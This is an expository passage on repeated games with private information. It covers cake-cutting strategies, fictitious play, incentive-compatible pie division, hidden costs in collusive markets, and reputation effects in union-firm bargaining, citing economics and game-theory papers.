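Alice's cap on Bob's average payoff is useless in practice. Bob can never average more than 1, and the cap doesn't fall below 1 until about 3 × 10¹⁶ rounds have passed, which would take almost a billion years at one cake per second.

The length of the list causes this. To approximate Bob's tastes to within ε, Alice needs a number of slices proportional to 1/ε, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of slices. Each candidate therefore has so little weight that it can get far ahead of one half before it has much effect on where she cuts. Her own minimum doesn't have this problem, because her exact density is on the list with a weight of 1/16.

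These are proven worst-case bounds, and the proof rounds generously. Counting the 14-slice densities exactly, instead of using the general upper limit, reduces the 3 × 10¹⁶ rounds to about 5 × 10¹² with the same argument. Alice's actual play might bring a typical Bob's share down much sooner than that. She would also do far better if she knew that his tastes came from a short list, as the example with two candidates shows. Any program that used her strategy would need a finite list anyway, since it could not add up infinitely many terms.

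Bob's cap is practical by comparison, although he has to know roughly how long the game will last to choose his intervals. Alice's bounds hold at every point in the game.

### Two learners who aren't trying to enforce anything

The players can also end up with half each without either of them aiming for it. In fictitious play, a learning rule from 1951, each player assumes the opponent will keep choosing actions with the same frequencies as in the past and plays a best response to those frequencies. Brânzei and colleagues apply this rule to the version of the game in which both players move at once.

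If Bob has taken the right piece more often than the left, Alice's best response is to cut at 1, because she would get the whole cake if he went right again. If he has gone left more often, she cuts at 0. Bob's best response is to pick the side whose pieces so far would have been worth more to him in total.

In the running example, suppose Alice cuts at 1/2 in round 1 and Bob takes the right piece, and that each does the same whenever they are indifferent. Alice then gets the whole cake in round 2 and Bob gets it in rounds 3 and 4. After an ordinary cut in round 5, Alice gets everything in rounds 6 and 7 and Bob in rounds 8 to 10. After another in round 11, Alice gets everything in rounds 12 to 15 and Bob in rounds 16 to 20. Over the 20 rounds, Alice averages 0.425 per round and Bob 0.5875.

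The proof tracks how many more times Bob has chosen the right piece than the left, and how much more the left pieces have been worth to him in total than the right ones. Plotted against each other, these running totals spiral around the origin. The spiral widens only when it crosses an axis, by at most 2 each time, and the wider it is, the longer it takes to reach the next axis. Its size after T rounds is therefore of order √T. Bob's total payoff differs from T/2 by at most half that size. In nearly every round, one player gets the entire cake and the other gets nothing, so their payoffs add up to 1 and Alice's total follows from Bob's.

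Bob's average after T rounds is then within √10/√T of one half, and Alice's is within twice that. For 10,000 rounds, these bounds are about 0.03 and 0.06. They hold however the players break ties. In some other games, badly chosen tie-breaking makes fictitious play converge much more slowly than 1/√T, as Daskalakis and Pan showed in 2014, disproving Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that it always converges at that rate.

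The result applies only when both players learn in this way. If Alice knows that Bob is using fictitious play, she can predict his next choice and take the whole cake every day. Brânzei and colleagues leave for future work the case where both players use randomised learning rules, such as exponential weights.

### One half each or 0.6 each

An average of one half for both players is equitable but wasteful. Suppose Alice cuts at 0.6 every day and Bob alternates between the pieces. Both get 0.6 when he takes the right piece, but only 0.4 when he takes the left, because each then has the piece the other prefers. They average 0.5 each, although both would get 0.6 every day if Bob always took the right piece.

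In the running example, the enforced half is no better for either player than any of the sensible cuts, and worse for at least one of them:

| Outcome | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob alternates | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cut at 1/2, Bob takes right (highest sum) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Cut at 7/12, Bob takes right (highest product of gains over one half) | 0.583 | 0.625 | 1.208 |
| Cut at 0.6, Bob takes right (highest minimum) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
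| Cut at 2/3, Bob takes right (Alice's Stackelberg value) | 0.667 | 0.5 | 1.167 |

Enforcing the half doesn't benefit the player who does it. If Alice cuts at 2/3, Bob gets 0.5 whether he alternates or takes his favourite piece, so alternating only lowers her share from 0.667 to 0.5. If Alice is cautious and cuts at 1/2, he loses 0.25 a day by alternating. The enforced half is best understood as a threat. It is the minimax value of both players, and the theorems show that each can hold the other down to it without knowing the other's values. By the logic of the folk theorem, patient players could use that threat to support 0.6 each, if they could work out where to cut.

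Alice can't find the equitable cut from Bob's choices alone. An honest Bob with a midpoint of 2/3 takes the right piece at every cut to the left of it, whether he values that piece at 0.51 or 0.99. Another Bob might have a density of 0.75 on the first two thirds of the cake and 1.5 on the last third. His midpoint is also 2/3, and he makes exactly the same choices as the Bob of the running example, but the equitable cut for him is at 4/7, where he and Alice both get about 0.571. Alice can therefore exploit Bob knowing only his midpoint, but she needs to know more to treat him equitably. With three or more cuts, she could map his whole density from his choices, as in *Dueling over Multiple Pieces of Dessert*, but he would still know nothing about hers.

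The simplest alternative is for both to state values. They start with a proposed cut at 1/2, where Alice reports that the left piece is worth 0.5 to her and Bob reports that the right piece is worth 0.75 to him. Since Alice's number is lower, they move the cut to the right and halve the remaining stretch each time. At 3/4 the numbers are 0.75 and 0.375, at 5/8 they are 0.625 and 0.5625, and ten answers from each player locate the cut to within a thousandth of the cake. (No finite number of such questions can find an equitable cut exactly for every pair of valuations.)

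Each player has to trust the other's answers, but both have the same reason to lie as the rendering agent in the server example. If Bob claims to value the cake evenly, the cut is at 1/2 and he gets 0.75. If Alice claims to have Bob's tastes, the cut is at 2/3 and she gets 0.667.

Suppose both answer honestly, so Alice now knows that Bob's midpoint is 2/3. If she cuts there, Bob can take the left piece without losing anything and leave her with 1/3. He loses more by punishing smaller breaches. If Alice cuts at 0.61, Bob loses 0.17 that day by refusing the right piece, but only 0.015 compared with the agreed cut by accepting it. He would need about 11 days at the agreed cut to make up the difference.

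Honest answers also make the longer-term threat much faster. Without them, even Bob's cap on Alice guarantees nothing over ten rounds, which is about as far ahead as a player with a discount factor of 0.9 looks. If Bob knows Alice's values, he can respond to a breach by leaving her the piece she likes less from then on. Her best cut is then at 1/2, which gives her 0.5 and him 0.75, so he has every reason to carry out the threat. Even if he lets her keep 2/3 on the day of the breach, the rule for the contractors' grim trigger shows that she does better to stay at 0.6 when her discount factor is at least

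(2/3 − 0.6)/(2/3 − 1/2) = 0.4.

That takes less patience than the contractors needed, but it works only if the answers were true, and here too a player's later choices may not expose a lie. The threat of one half each doesn't solve the separate problem of giving the players a reason to tell the truth.

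## The pie with a cherry: which shares survive when players can misreport

In the late 1960s, Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler worked out much of the theory of repeated games with private information in reports for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The book that collects this work opens with two players who repeatedly divide a pie. One part of the pie has a cherry on it, and neither player knows how much the other likes cherries. A threat may hold the players to a division once they have agreed on it, but a fair division depends on tastes that each player can misreport.

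*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Discounting* (Pęski, 2012) gives a version in which player 1 proposes each day how to divide the two parts, and player 2 accepts or refuses. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing that day. Both players have private tastes in Pęski's version, but to simplify the arithmetic, suppose that only player 2 does and that the parts are equal halves. Player 1 values each half at 0.5. Player 2 has one of two types, which never changes. If player 2 is keen on the cherry, the half with the cherry is worth 0.75 to them and the other half 0.25. If player 2 is only mildly fond of it, the values are 0.6 and 0.4.

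In cut-and-choose, each player could secure half the cake. Here, player 2 can hold player 1 to nothing by refusing every offer, and player 1 can hold player 2 to almost nothing by making tiny offers. Both minimax values are therefore zero, and no division of the pie gives either player less than that. If player 1 knew player 2's type, the folk theorem would allow patient players almost any division, so only the chance to misreport narrows the range.

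### Revealing everything on the first day

Pęski proves that patient players can come as close as they like to any equilibrium payoff of this game with a plan in which every type reveals itself immediately. For example, player 2 might accept the first offer if keen and refuse it if mild. From the second day on, the players follow the division they agreed for that type. With a discount factor of 0.999, the first day counts for only a thousandth of the average, so small changes to the later shares can make up for what a player gains or loses that day.

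Such a plan has to be incentive compatible, meaning that neither type of player 2 gains by posing as the other, and individually rational, meaning that no player's payoff after the revelation falls below that player's minimax value. Patient players can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs that satisfy both conditions.

If player 1 offers less than the plan requires, player 2 refuses offers for a while. If player 2 refuses a proper offer, player 1 offers only crumbs for a while, which punishes both keen and mild players. In games where no single action punishes every type, Pęski uses a discounted form of approachability, the method Alice used to cap the average payoff of every possible type of Bob.

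When dividing the pie, players never gain by revealing their tastes later. Suppose that keen and mild players behave alike for a thousand days and separate only then. They could instead separate on the first day and spend the same proportion of the remaining time on the common behaviour. Patient players' average payoffs would hardly change, and neither would anyone's incentive to lie. Early revelation could fail only if a player who now knows the other's type prefers to break off rather than go through the postponed days, which can't happen with the pie because no division gives anyone less than zero. In other games it can happen, and players may then reach payoffs through gradual revelation that they couldn't reach by revealing everything at once.

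The theorem covers games with known own payoffs, where a player's payoff depends on everyone's actions and its own type, but not on the types of others. Private tastes fit this description, but a baker's private knowledge that the pie is stale doesn't, because it affects what the pie is worth to the other player. Pęski also assumes that there are finitely many types, each with some chance of being the true one, that types are drawn once, that everyone sees every action, and that the players share one discount factor. Finally, the players must be able to vary their payoffs, and those of each possible type, independently of one another, at least a little. The right to refuse makes this possible in the example, since a refusal lowers everyone's payoff at once.

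For games in general, the published version, *Repeated games with incomplete information and discounting* (Pęski, 2014), adds a condition about belief-free equilibria, which Johannes Hörner and Stefano Lovo had studied in 2009. In a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best reply whatever the other players' types are. The equilibrium therefore holds even if the players disagree about how likely each type is, or are badly mistaken. One belief-free equilibrium for the pie is to cut both parts in half every day, whatever the players claim to like.

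Pęski requires such an equilibrium to survive small changes in the payoffs. Nearly every two-player game in which only one player has private information meets this requirement. If both players have private information, a belief-free equilibrium may not exist, and Pęski leaves open which payoffs patient players can reach in that case.

### What honesty costs in the pie

Player 2 prefers the cherry half to the plain half, whether its preference is keen or mild, while player 1 doesn't care which half its share comes from. An efficient division therefore never leaves player 1 with some of the cherry half while player 2 has some of the plain half. If it did, they could swap slices of equal size, and player 2 would gain without making player 1 worse off.

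Suppose player 1 takes the whole plain half and player 2 gets a fraction s of the cherry half. Player 1's share is then worth 0.5 + 0.5(1 − s), or 1 − 0.5s. A keen player 2 values its share at 0.75s, and the two values are equal when

s = 1/1.25 = 0.8,

which gives each player 0.6. A mild player 2 values its share at 0.6s, so the equitable fraction is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and each player gets about 0.545. The mild player receives more cake because it likes the cherry half less.

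This rule is not incentive compatible. A keen player 2 who claims to be mild gets 0.91 of the cherry half, which it values at 0.68, compared with 0.6 for telling the truth. The lie reduces player 1's value from 0.6 to 0.545. As in the server example, nothing that happens afterwards exposes the lie. A mild player 2 has no reason to claim to be keen, because it would then get 80 per cent of the cherry half, which it values at only 0.48.

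No other efficient rule avoids the problem by treating the types differently. Let s be the fraction of the cherry half that player 2 gets after claiming to be keen, and t the fraction after claiming to be mild. If player 1 keeps part of the cherry half in both cases, efficiency gives player 2 none of the plain half. Honesty then requires

0.75s ≥ 0.75t and 0.6t ≥ 0.6s.

The first inequality keeps the keen player honest and the second the mild one. Both hold only if s = t. (Rules that give player 2 the entire cherry half and some of the plain half fail for the same reason, because both types would claim whatever brings more plain cake.)

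The players can still choose what fraction of the cherry half player 2 gets, as long as it is the same for both types. Any fraction from 5/6 to 1 is proportional, since it gives player 1 and both types of player 2 at least half the pie by their own values. If keen and mild are equally likely, a fraction of about 0.85 makes the division equitable on average. Player 1 gets 0.574, and player 2 gets 0.638 if keen and 0.511 if mild, an average of 0.574.

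Exact equitability for both types is also possible, but it wastes some value. Suppose a player 2 who claims to be mild gets 72.5 per cent of the cherry half and 22.5 per cent of the plain half. A mild player values this share at 0.435 + 0.09 = 0.525, and player 1 values the remainder at 0.525 as well. A keen player values the same share at exactly 0.6, which it can also get by telling the truth. The extra plain cake makes up for the missing cherry cake for a mild player, but not for a keen one. Player 1 still couldn't detect a lie under this rule, but player 2 no longer gains by lying.

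| Rule | If player 2 is keen: player 1, player 2 | If player 2 is mild: player 1, player 2 | Efficient? | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equitable and efficient for the claimed type | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.545, 0.545 | yes | yes, for the keen type |
| 85% of the cherry half for either type | 0.574, 0.638 | 0.574, 0.511 | yes | no |
| Claimed mild type gets some plain cake | 0.600, 0.600 | 0.525, 0.525 | only if keen | no |

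Patient players can sustain the payoffs in the last two rows, or come arbitrarily close to them. When keen and mild are equally likely, each player averages 0.574 with a single fraction and 0.5625 with exact equitability. Making the division equitable for each type therefore lowers the players' average payoffs by about 2 per cent.

The conflict between efficiency and equitability arises because player 1 doesn't know how strongly player 2 prefers the cherry half. It would disappear if player 1 only had to find out which half player 2 prefers. If the mild player is replaced by one who values the cherry half at 0.4 and the plain half at 0.6, the efficient equitable division gives this new player 91 per cent of the plain half. Both types then tell the truth without any extra incentive, because a keen player who posed as the new type would get a share worth 0.23 to it instead of 0.6, and the new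 type would get only 0.32 by posing as keen.

The harm also depends on how likely the troublesome type is. If player 2 is keen with probability 0.99, the rule with plain cake gives player 1 an average of 0.599, almost the full 0.6. Cripps and Thomas (2003), in *Some Asymptotic Results in Discounted Repeated Games of One-Sided Incomplete Information*, prove more generally that when both players have the same discount factor, a result close to the folk theorem still holds with a small amount of private information. But if the informed player is far more patient than the other, even a slight doubt about its type can abruptly change which payoffs are possible in equilibrium.

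Lies about facts are easier to catch than lies about tastes, because the other player may have its own evidence about the facts. Player 1 has no comparable way to check how much player 2 likes cherries. In Sugaya and Yamamoto (2020), *Common learning and cooperation in repeated games*, two firms enter a new market without knowing how profitable it is. Each sees the other's prices but only its own sales. In the equilibrium the paper constructs, each firm collects sales figures for a long stretch and then reports its conclusion through the price it sets. The market's profitability affects both firms' sales, so each can check the other's report against its own figures. If the report would be plausible in a good market but not in a bad one, the firm can respond with a course of play that hurts the other only if the market is bad. Sugaya and Yamamoto recover the folk theorem this way, as long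 as neither firm can prevent the other from learning and the firms' signals are correlated.

### Firms that share a market

Firms that secretly agree to divide a market face the same problem when each knows only its own production costs. Economists usually study such agreements to detect or prevent them, since they raise prices for buyers. Pęski treats every outcome as equivalent to one in which the firms take turns as the only seller, each for some fraction of the time. A firm can always earn zero by staying out, and its rivals can keep it from earning more by flooding the market or pricing low.

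As with the pie, patient firms can approximate any equilibrium payoffs by revealing all their costs at once. The proof is harder here because a high-cost firm may lose money during some of the postponed periods. Pęski divides these periods unevenly among the possible cost reports, so that no firm's average payoff after the revelation falls below zero and no firm gains a new reason to lie.

An earlier result by Susan Athey and Kyle Bagwell (2008) seems to suggest the opposite. In their model, buyers take a fixed quantity at any price up to some limit and nothing above it. They show that, among symmetric equilibria, sufficiently patient firms maximise their expected joint profit by all charging the same price and taking equal market shares, whatever their costs. The firms reveal nothing about their costs, and a high-cost firm keeps producing goods that its rival could make more cheaply.

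An example shows why firms might accept this waste. Two firms can together sell one unit per round at a price of up to 10, and each firm's cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability. With equal shares at a price of 10, a firm averages (10 − 2)/2 = 4 when its cost is 2 and (10 − 4)/2 = 3 when it is 4. Giving the whole market to the cheaper firm whenever their costs differ would save 1 in each of those rounds. But a firm that reports a low cost would then expect 3/4 of the market, and one that reports a high cost would expect 1/4. Both firms would therefore report a low cost, whatever their true costs.

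The price that goes with a low-cost report has to fall to 6 to stop high-cost firms from lying. A high-cost firm then expects 3/4 × (6 − 4) = 1.5 from lying, the same as the 1/4 × (10 − 4) it gets from honesty. But a low-cost firm earns only 3/4 × (6 − 2) = 3. Both types are worse off than with equal shares, because the price cut passes more than the savings on to buyers.

Equal shares aren't always best under this kind of demand. If the two possible costs were 1 and 9, the same scheme would need a price cut of only about 0.67, and the firms would average 3.25 each instead of 2.5. Athey and Bagwell's result therefore depends on their assumption that the distribution of costs is log-concave, which means roughly that it has a single peak and no heavy tails.

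Pęski argues that the result also depends on the form of demand. In Athey and Bagwell's model, a firm that has the market to itself does best to charge the most that buyers will pay, whatever its costs. If buyers instead purchase less as the price rises, a high-cost firm prefers to charge more and sell less than a low-cost firm does.

Suppose the price is 30 minus the quantity sold, and unit costs are 10 or 19.6 with equal probability. In a period on its own, a low-cost firm does best to sell 10 units at a price of 20, which earns it 100. A high-cost firm does best to sell 5.2 units at 24.8, which earns it about 27. If it sold 10 units to hide its costs, it would earn only 4.

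If the firms take turns and both always sell 10 units, a low-cost firm averages 50 and a high-cost one averages 2. If each firm instead chooses its own quantity during its turns, the low-cost firm still averages 50, but the high-cost firm averages 13.5. Neither has any reason to misrepresent its cost, because its share of the time doesn't depend on what it sells. Pęski uses this argument to show that when firms with different costs prefer different monopoly prices or quantities, patient firms have no Pareto-optimal equilibrium in which their behaviour hides their costs. In Athey and Bagwell's result, firms don't reveal their costs and they split the market equally. The improvement doesn't require unequal market shares, so it overturns the first part of that result more directly than the second.

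In this example the firms can do better still by abandoning equal shares. They give the whole market to the lower-cost firm when their costs differ and toss a coin for it when they don't. A low-cost firm then expects a profit of 75. A high-cost firm that tells the truth has a one-in-four chance of getting the market and earning 27, so it expects about 6.8. If it claims a low cost, its chance rises to three in four, but it earns only 4 if it gets the market, or 3 on average. Telling the truth is therefore more profitable, and a firm's average profit over both types rises from about 32 to about 41.

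This equilibrium isn't belief-free. If a high-cost firm knew that its rival had low costs, it would expect to earn 0 by telling the truth and 2 by lying. The firms must therefore report simultaneously, while each is still unsure of the other's costs. Pęski uses a Cournot example of this kind, where firms choose quantities, to show that belief-free equilibria can fail to reach the most efficient outcome.

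The two accounts don't contradict each other. Firms can reveal their costs in the first round and then ignore what they learned, so a plan with full revelation can come very close to Athey and Bagwell's payoffs. Revealing costs slightly lowers the firms' payoffs for any discount factor below 1, so the best equilibrium in Athey and Bagwell's model avoids it. Pęski's theorem also doesn't strictly cover that model, because it allows a continuum of costs and its demand leaves too little room to vary the payoffs.

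### Types that change over time

A player may have a good reason to stop cooperating for a while, such as a firm whose costs rise and fall during an agreement. *Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2015) begins with the trenches of the First World War, where soldiers often held their fire as long as the other side did. Commanders ordered raids to break up these truces. The soldiers under attack couldn't tell an ordered raid from treachery, but restraint usually returned after a time.

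Their main example is a joint project in which two players decide each round whether to invest. Player 1's cost of investing is sometimes low and sometimes high, and only player 1 knows which. The players can't talk, so player 2 has to infer the cost from what player 1 does. The following numbers satisfy the example's conditions. If both invest, each receives 5 before costs, and if only one invests, each receives 1.5. Player 2's cost is always 4, and player 1's is either 4 or 8.

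When player 1's cost is low, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 if they invest together, but a player who lets the other invest alone gets 1.5 and leaves the investor with −2.5. When the cost is high, their joint payoff is highest if neither invests. If both knew player 1's cost, they would invest together exactly when it was low. Because player 2 doesn't know it, player 1 can only signal that the cost has risen by leaving player 2 to invest alone in the round when it first rises, which looks like cheating.

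Escobar and Llanes find two ways for the players to continue. Player 2 can copy what player 1 did in the previous round. Player 1 then has to restart cooperation by investing alone once the cost falls, losing 2.5 in that round. Or both can stop investing for a fixed number of rounds and then try again, without player 1 having to invest alone first. The table gives the players' combined average payoff per round when a spell of low cost lasts ten rounds on average. "Forgive at once" means that player 2 always invests.

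| Average length of a high-cost spell | Cost known to both | Player 2 copies | Both wait one round | Forgive at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 1.00 | **0.80** | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 rounds | 1.50 | 1.20 | **1.26** | 1.25 |
| 2 rounds | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.44 | **1.50** |

Of the three, copying works best when high costs last a long time, because player 2 would otherwise keep investing alone. When high costs pass quickly, a costly gesture to restart cooperation isn't worth making. None of the three reaches the payoff the players would get if both knew the cost, and greater patience doesn't close the gap. If the losses from hidden costs are large enough, the players do best by never investing.

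Forgiveness invites abuse. If player 2 always invests, player 1 gets 1.5 instead of 1 by skipping a round when its cost is low. Escobar and Llanes therefore have player 2 forgive without forgetting. Player 2 keeps track of how often player 1 has failed to invest, and the players enter a punishment phase if this happens suspiciously often. In the last row of the table, player 1's cost should be high in about 167 of every 1,000 rounds, with a standard deviation of about 18. A player 1 who skipped 300 rounds would almost certainly be lying. And once the number of skips is limited, player 1 does best to save them for rounds when its cost is high, since a skip is worth 4.5 then and only 0.5 otherwise. (In general, the expected pattern of actions depends on the whole history, so Escobar and Llanes use a more elaborate statistical test than a simple count.)

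Player 1 has no such protection in the game with the pie. Player 2's type never changes, so a keen player 2 who pretends to be mild makes only one false claim, and player 1 has no series of claims to compare with the odds.

Escobar and Llanes apply the same reasoning to firms that follow a price leader. When the leader's costs rise, it raises its price alone and loses customers until the other firm matches it. Escobar and Llanes cite a study of petrol stations in Quebec, where charging two cents a litre more than competitors for a few hours cut a station's sales for the day by around 35 to 50 per cent. A private message would cost the leader much less. Escobar and Juuso Toikka showed in 2013 that patient players can reach the efficient outcome if they can exchange messages before each round, but the law generally forbids competitors to discuss prices.

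Even players who can't talk lose less if they meet more often, because conditions then change less from one round to the next. If high and low costs each last 100 rounds on average instead of 10, copying gives the players a combined 0.98 per round instead of 0.80, out of a possible 1. Escobar and Llanes show that the loss from hidden information almost disappears as meetings become very frequent, because a brief signal is enough to mark a long-lasting change.

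## The union and the firm: a reputation for refusing to concede

A player may not know the other side's tastes or costs, or even whether it weighs payoffs at all. Some negotiators never lower a demand, and a program may have no instruction for conceding. A commitment type is a player that follows one fixed strategy regardless of its payoff. Such players may be rare, but even a small chance of meeting one can change the division, because a rational player can gain by imitating one. Depending on the strategy, this uncertainty may help both players or only one.

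### A doubt that helps both players

Two firms bidding against each other for a series of contracts will bid low on all of them if they know which is the last. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) shows how a small doubt about how a rival will play can restore high bids. Suppose firm B thinks there is a small chance q that firm A can only play tit-for-tat, bidding high on the first contract and then copying B's previous bid. Otherwise A is rational. Compared with both bidding low, each firm gains 2 per contract if both bid high. If only one bids low, it gains 4 and the other loses 1.

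1. If A's rationality ever becomes common knowledge (both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on), the backward reasoning applies and both firms bid low from then on.
2. After a low bid from B, a rational A therefore bids low too. A high bid would expose it and bring it nothing.
3. With n contracts left, B can bid high until A first bids low, and bid low from then on. If A plays tit-for-tat, B gains 2n. If A is rational, B loses at most 1. B can therefore expect at least 2qn − 1, or at least 2q(n − 1) − 2 if it has just bid low and must first win A back.
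4. By playing tit-for-tat, a rational A stays within 5 of B's total, because B can undercut A at most once more than A undercuts B. A can therefore expect at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
5. If A undercuts B now, it gains at most 4 and nothing afterwards. If it bids high, it loses at most 1 now and can expect at least 2q(n − 2) − 7 later. Bidding high is better whenever n is greater than 2 + 6/q.

When q is 10 per cent, a rational A imitates tit-for-tat until only 62 contracts remain. B may still bid low occasionally, but Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of contracts with a low bid has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. In any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both firms, neither bids low while more than 63 contracts remain, so at least 937 of 1,000 contracts go at the high price. The true number is probably larger, because the bounds are loose. For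 example, if B were certain that A played tit-for-tat, B would bid low only on the last contract, but the formula allows for low bids on the last nine.

Even if B knows that A is rational, A may not be sure that B knows. A then keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving B, and B pretends to be deceived because it benefits from the high prices too.

But the outcome depends on the kind of doubt. Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about whether a firm enjoys cooperating with a cooperative rival. If only one firm's payoffs are in doubt in this way, both still bid low throughout. If both firms' payoffs are, they can cooperate until near the end, but bidding low throughout is also an equilibrium.

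Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the tit-for-tat model experimentally and found that it predicted behaviour well. A selfish player can also cooperate to pass as someone who cares about fairness, a case Duffy and Muñoz-García analyse in *Cooperation and signaling with uncertain social preferences*. The partner cooperates in every round, including the last, when the selfish player defects. Under some conditions, the uncertainty still leaves one player better off and neither worse off than if the types were known.

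### A firm that may never give way

A reputation for toughness works against the other player. In an example from Pęski, a union and a firm each choose a weak or a tough stance every round. The firm's type is either normal or tough, and only the firm knows which. The number x, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the tough firm's payoffs resemble the normal firm's.

| Union | Firm | Union gets | Normal firm gets | Tough firm gets | Tough firm, x = 0 | Tough firm, x = 0.1 |
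|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| weak | weak | 2 | 2 | 2x | 0 | 0.2 |
| weak | tough | 0 | 4 | 1 + 3x | 1 | 1.3 |
| tough | weak | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tough | tough | −2 | −2 | 1 − 3x | 1 | 0.7 |

If the union knew the firm was normal, each side could hold the other to zero by staying tough, and patient players could sustain almost any split of the 4 available per round. Now suppose x is 0 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the firm is tough. The tough firm gets 1 from a tough stance whatever the union does, and 0 from a weak one, so it always takes the tough stance.

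A union that cared only about the current round would be tough only if it thought the firm was at least 50 per cent likely to give way. Each time the union expects this and the firm stays tough, the probability that the firm is the tough type at least doubles. Six such rounds raise that probability from 1 per cent to at least 64 per cent, and the union then gives way. A patient normal firm can therefore imitate the tough type, accept six bad rounds and collect 4 in every other round. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a general result of this kind in 1989 for a patient player who meets a series of short-lived opponents.

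A union that cares about the future might fight longer if it expected a reward. Schmidt (1993), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, studies games in which the strategy one player would most like to commit to holds the other to its minimax value. The first player then gets at least its commitment payoff as its discount factor approaches 1.

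*Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests* (Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer, 2005) extends the idea to players who are equally patient. For the result to hold, the union's best reply to the tough stance must give the firm the most it can get without pushing the union below its minimax value. This game meets that condition, because a union that gives way gets 0 and leaves the firm with 4. If both players are patient enough, the normal firm gets nearly 4 and the union nearly 0 in every equilibrium, however small the chance that the firm is tough. In most other games with equally patient players, a folk theorem still holds despite this kind of uncertainty, as Chan showed in 2000.

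### A small change in the tough firm's payoffs

The prediction depends on the union being unable to reward or punish the tough firm. If x is 0.1, the tough firm still prefers a tough stance in any single round. But it gets 1.3 when the union gives way and only 0.7 when the union fights, so the two sides now have something to bargain over.

Suppose the union and the firm agree that the union gives way in 60 per cent of rounds and the firm in the rest. The union averages 1.6 per round, a normal firm 2.4 and a tough firm 0.78. Each gets more than it could secure alone, which is 0 for the union and the normal firm and 0.7 for the tough firm. The union can punish either type by refusing to give way, so patient players can sustain this deal whatever the union believes about the firm. At x = 0 the deal would fail, because the tough firm would get 0.6 from accepting it and 1 from refusing.

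If x is only 0.01, deals of this kind give the union at most 0.23. Pęski shows that all equilibrium payoffs approach 4 for the normal firm and 0 for the union as x goes to zero. But this can take an extremely small x when tough firms are rare, because the players can also reveal the firm's type gradually. With x at 0.01 and a 1 per cent chance of a tough firm, Pęski's equations give an equilibrium in which a very patient union averages about 3.9 and a normal firm gets almost nothing:

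1. At the start, a normal firm gives way with a probability of almost 99 per cent. The union then takes nearly the whole 4 in every later round.
2. If the firm stays tough, the union puts the chance of a tough type at about 43 per cent, and both sides fight. A normal firm occasionally gives way during the fight. The longer it has held out, the better the terms it gets, from almost nothing at first to about 3.2 per round at the end. The improvement just covers the cost of the fight, so it doesn't matter to the firm when it gives way.
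3. When the union is finally sure that the firm is tough, they settle into a pattern in which the union gives way in about 84 per cent of rounds. In the rest, they fight or the firm gives way.

The union loses 2 in each round of fighting, but it is willing to continue because the firm may turn out to be normal. Even near the end of the fight, that outcome would still be worth about 0.8 per round to the union. At x = 0, a tough firm would accept only complete surrender, which gives a normal firm that imitates it 4 per round. Near the end, a normal firm would therefore not settle for much less than 4, and the union would have almost nothing to gain by fighting on.

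By the same equations, a 1 per cent chance of toughness guarantees the normal firm nothing unless x is about one eight-millionth or less. The firm's advantage therefore depends on the tough type being almost completely unresponsive. This is true of a frozen program that always plays tough, but not of a manager who merely enjoys winning.

### When either side may be obstinate

In *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000), both sides can have a reputation for refusing to concede. Two players bargain over a surplus worth 1 and get nothing until they agree. Player 1 demands a share α₁ and player 2 demands a share α₂, and the demands add up to more than 1. Each player may be an obstinate type that never accepts less than it has demanded. If offers are frequent, it no longer matters who makes them and when, and a rational player effectively chooses at each moment between holding out and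 accepting the other's terms.

A rational player must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little longer. If player 1 concedes, it gets 1 − α₂. Waiting costs it interest on that amount, at a rate of r₁(1 − α₂). But if player 2 concedes first, player 1 gets α₁ instead, a gain of α₁ + α₂ − 1. The cost and the expected gain are equal when player 2 concedes at the rate

λ₂ = r₁(1 − α₂)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

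By the same reasoning, player 1 concedes at the rate

λ₁ = r₂(1 − α₁)/(α₁ + α₂ − 1).

Each player's rate of concession thus depends on the other's impatience.

Suppose both demand 0.6, the interest rate is 0.1, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being obstinate. Both concession rates are then 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2. As time passes without a concession, each player becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. They become certain after −ln(0.01)/0.2, or about 23 time units, and any rational player has conceded by then. The average fight lasts only about 2.5 time units. Conceding at once is one of a rational player's best choices and yields 0.4, so each rational player expects 0.4. Together they lose a fifth of the surplus to delay, although each is almost certainly facing someone who would have accepted half.

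If 0.6 is the only demand an obstinate player might make, reducing the chance of obstinacy lengthens the longest possible fight but doesn't reduce this loss. But small differences between the players matter a great deal. Both players must become certain of each other's obstinacy at the same moment, because neither would concede just before the other was about to give up. If player 1 would otherwise take longer to convince player 2, it has to concede at the very start with some probability.

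| Change from the example | Player 1 concedes at once | Player 1 expects | Player 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Player 2 is obstinate with probability 2% | 50% of the time | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Player 2's interest rate is 0.05 | 90% of the time | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Player 2 demands 0.5 | 60% of the time | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In the last row, player 2 gets more by asking for less. Player 1 loses less by giving in to a modest demand, so player 2 has to concede at a faster rate to keep player 1 willing to wait. A rational player 2 would therefore probably concede early, so a player 2 that keeps holding out soon looks obstinate. If each player has a one-in-a-million chance of being obstinate, player 1 concedes at once about 94 per cent of the time.

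This is why the range of possible obstinate types matters. Abreu and Gul show that if obstinate players might make any of a wide range of demands, the delay disappears as such players become very rare, and each player's share becomes inversely proportional to their interest rate. Equally patient players get half each. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05, the more patient player gets 2/3.

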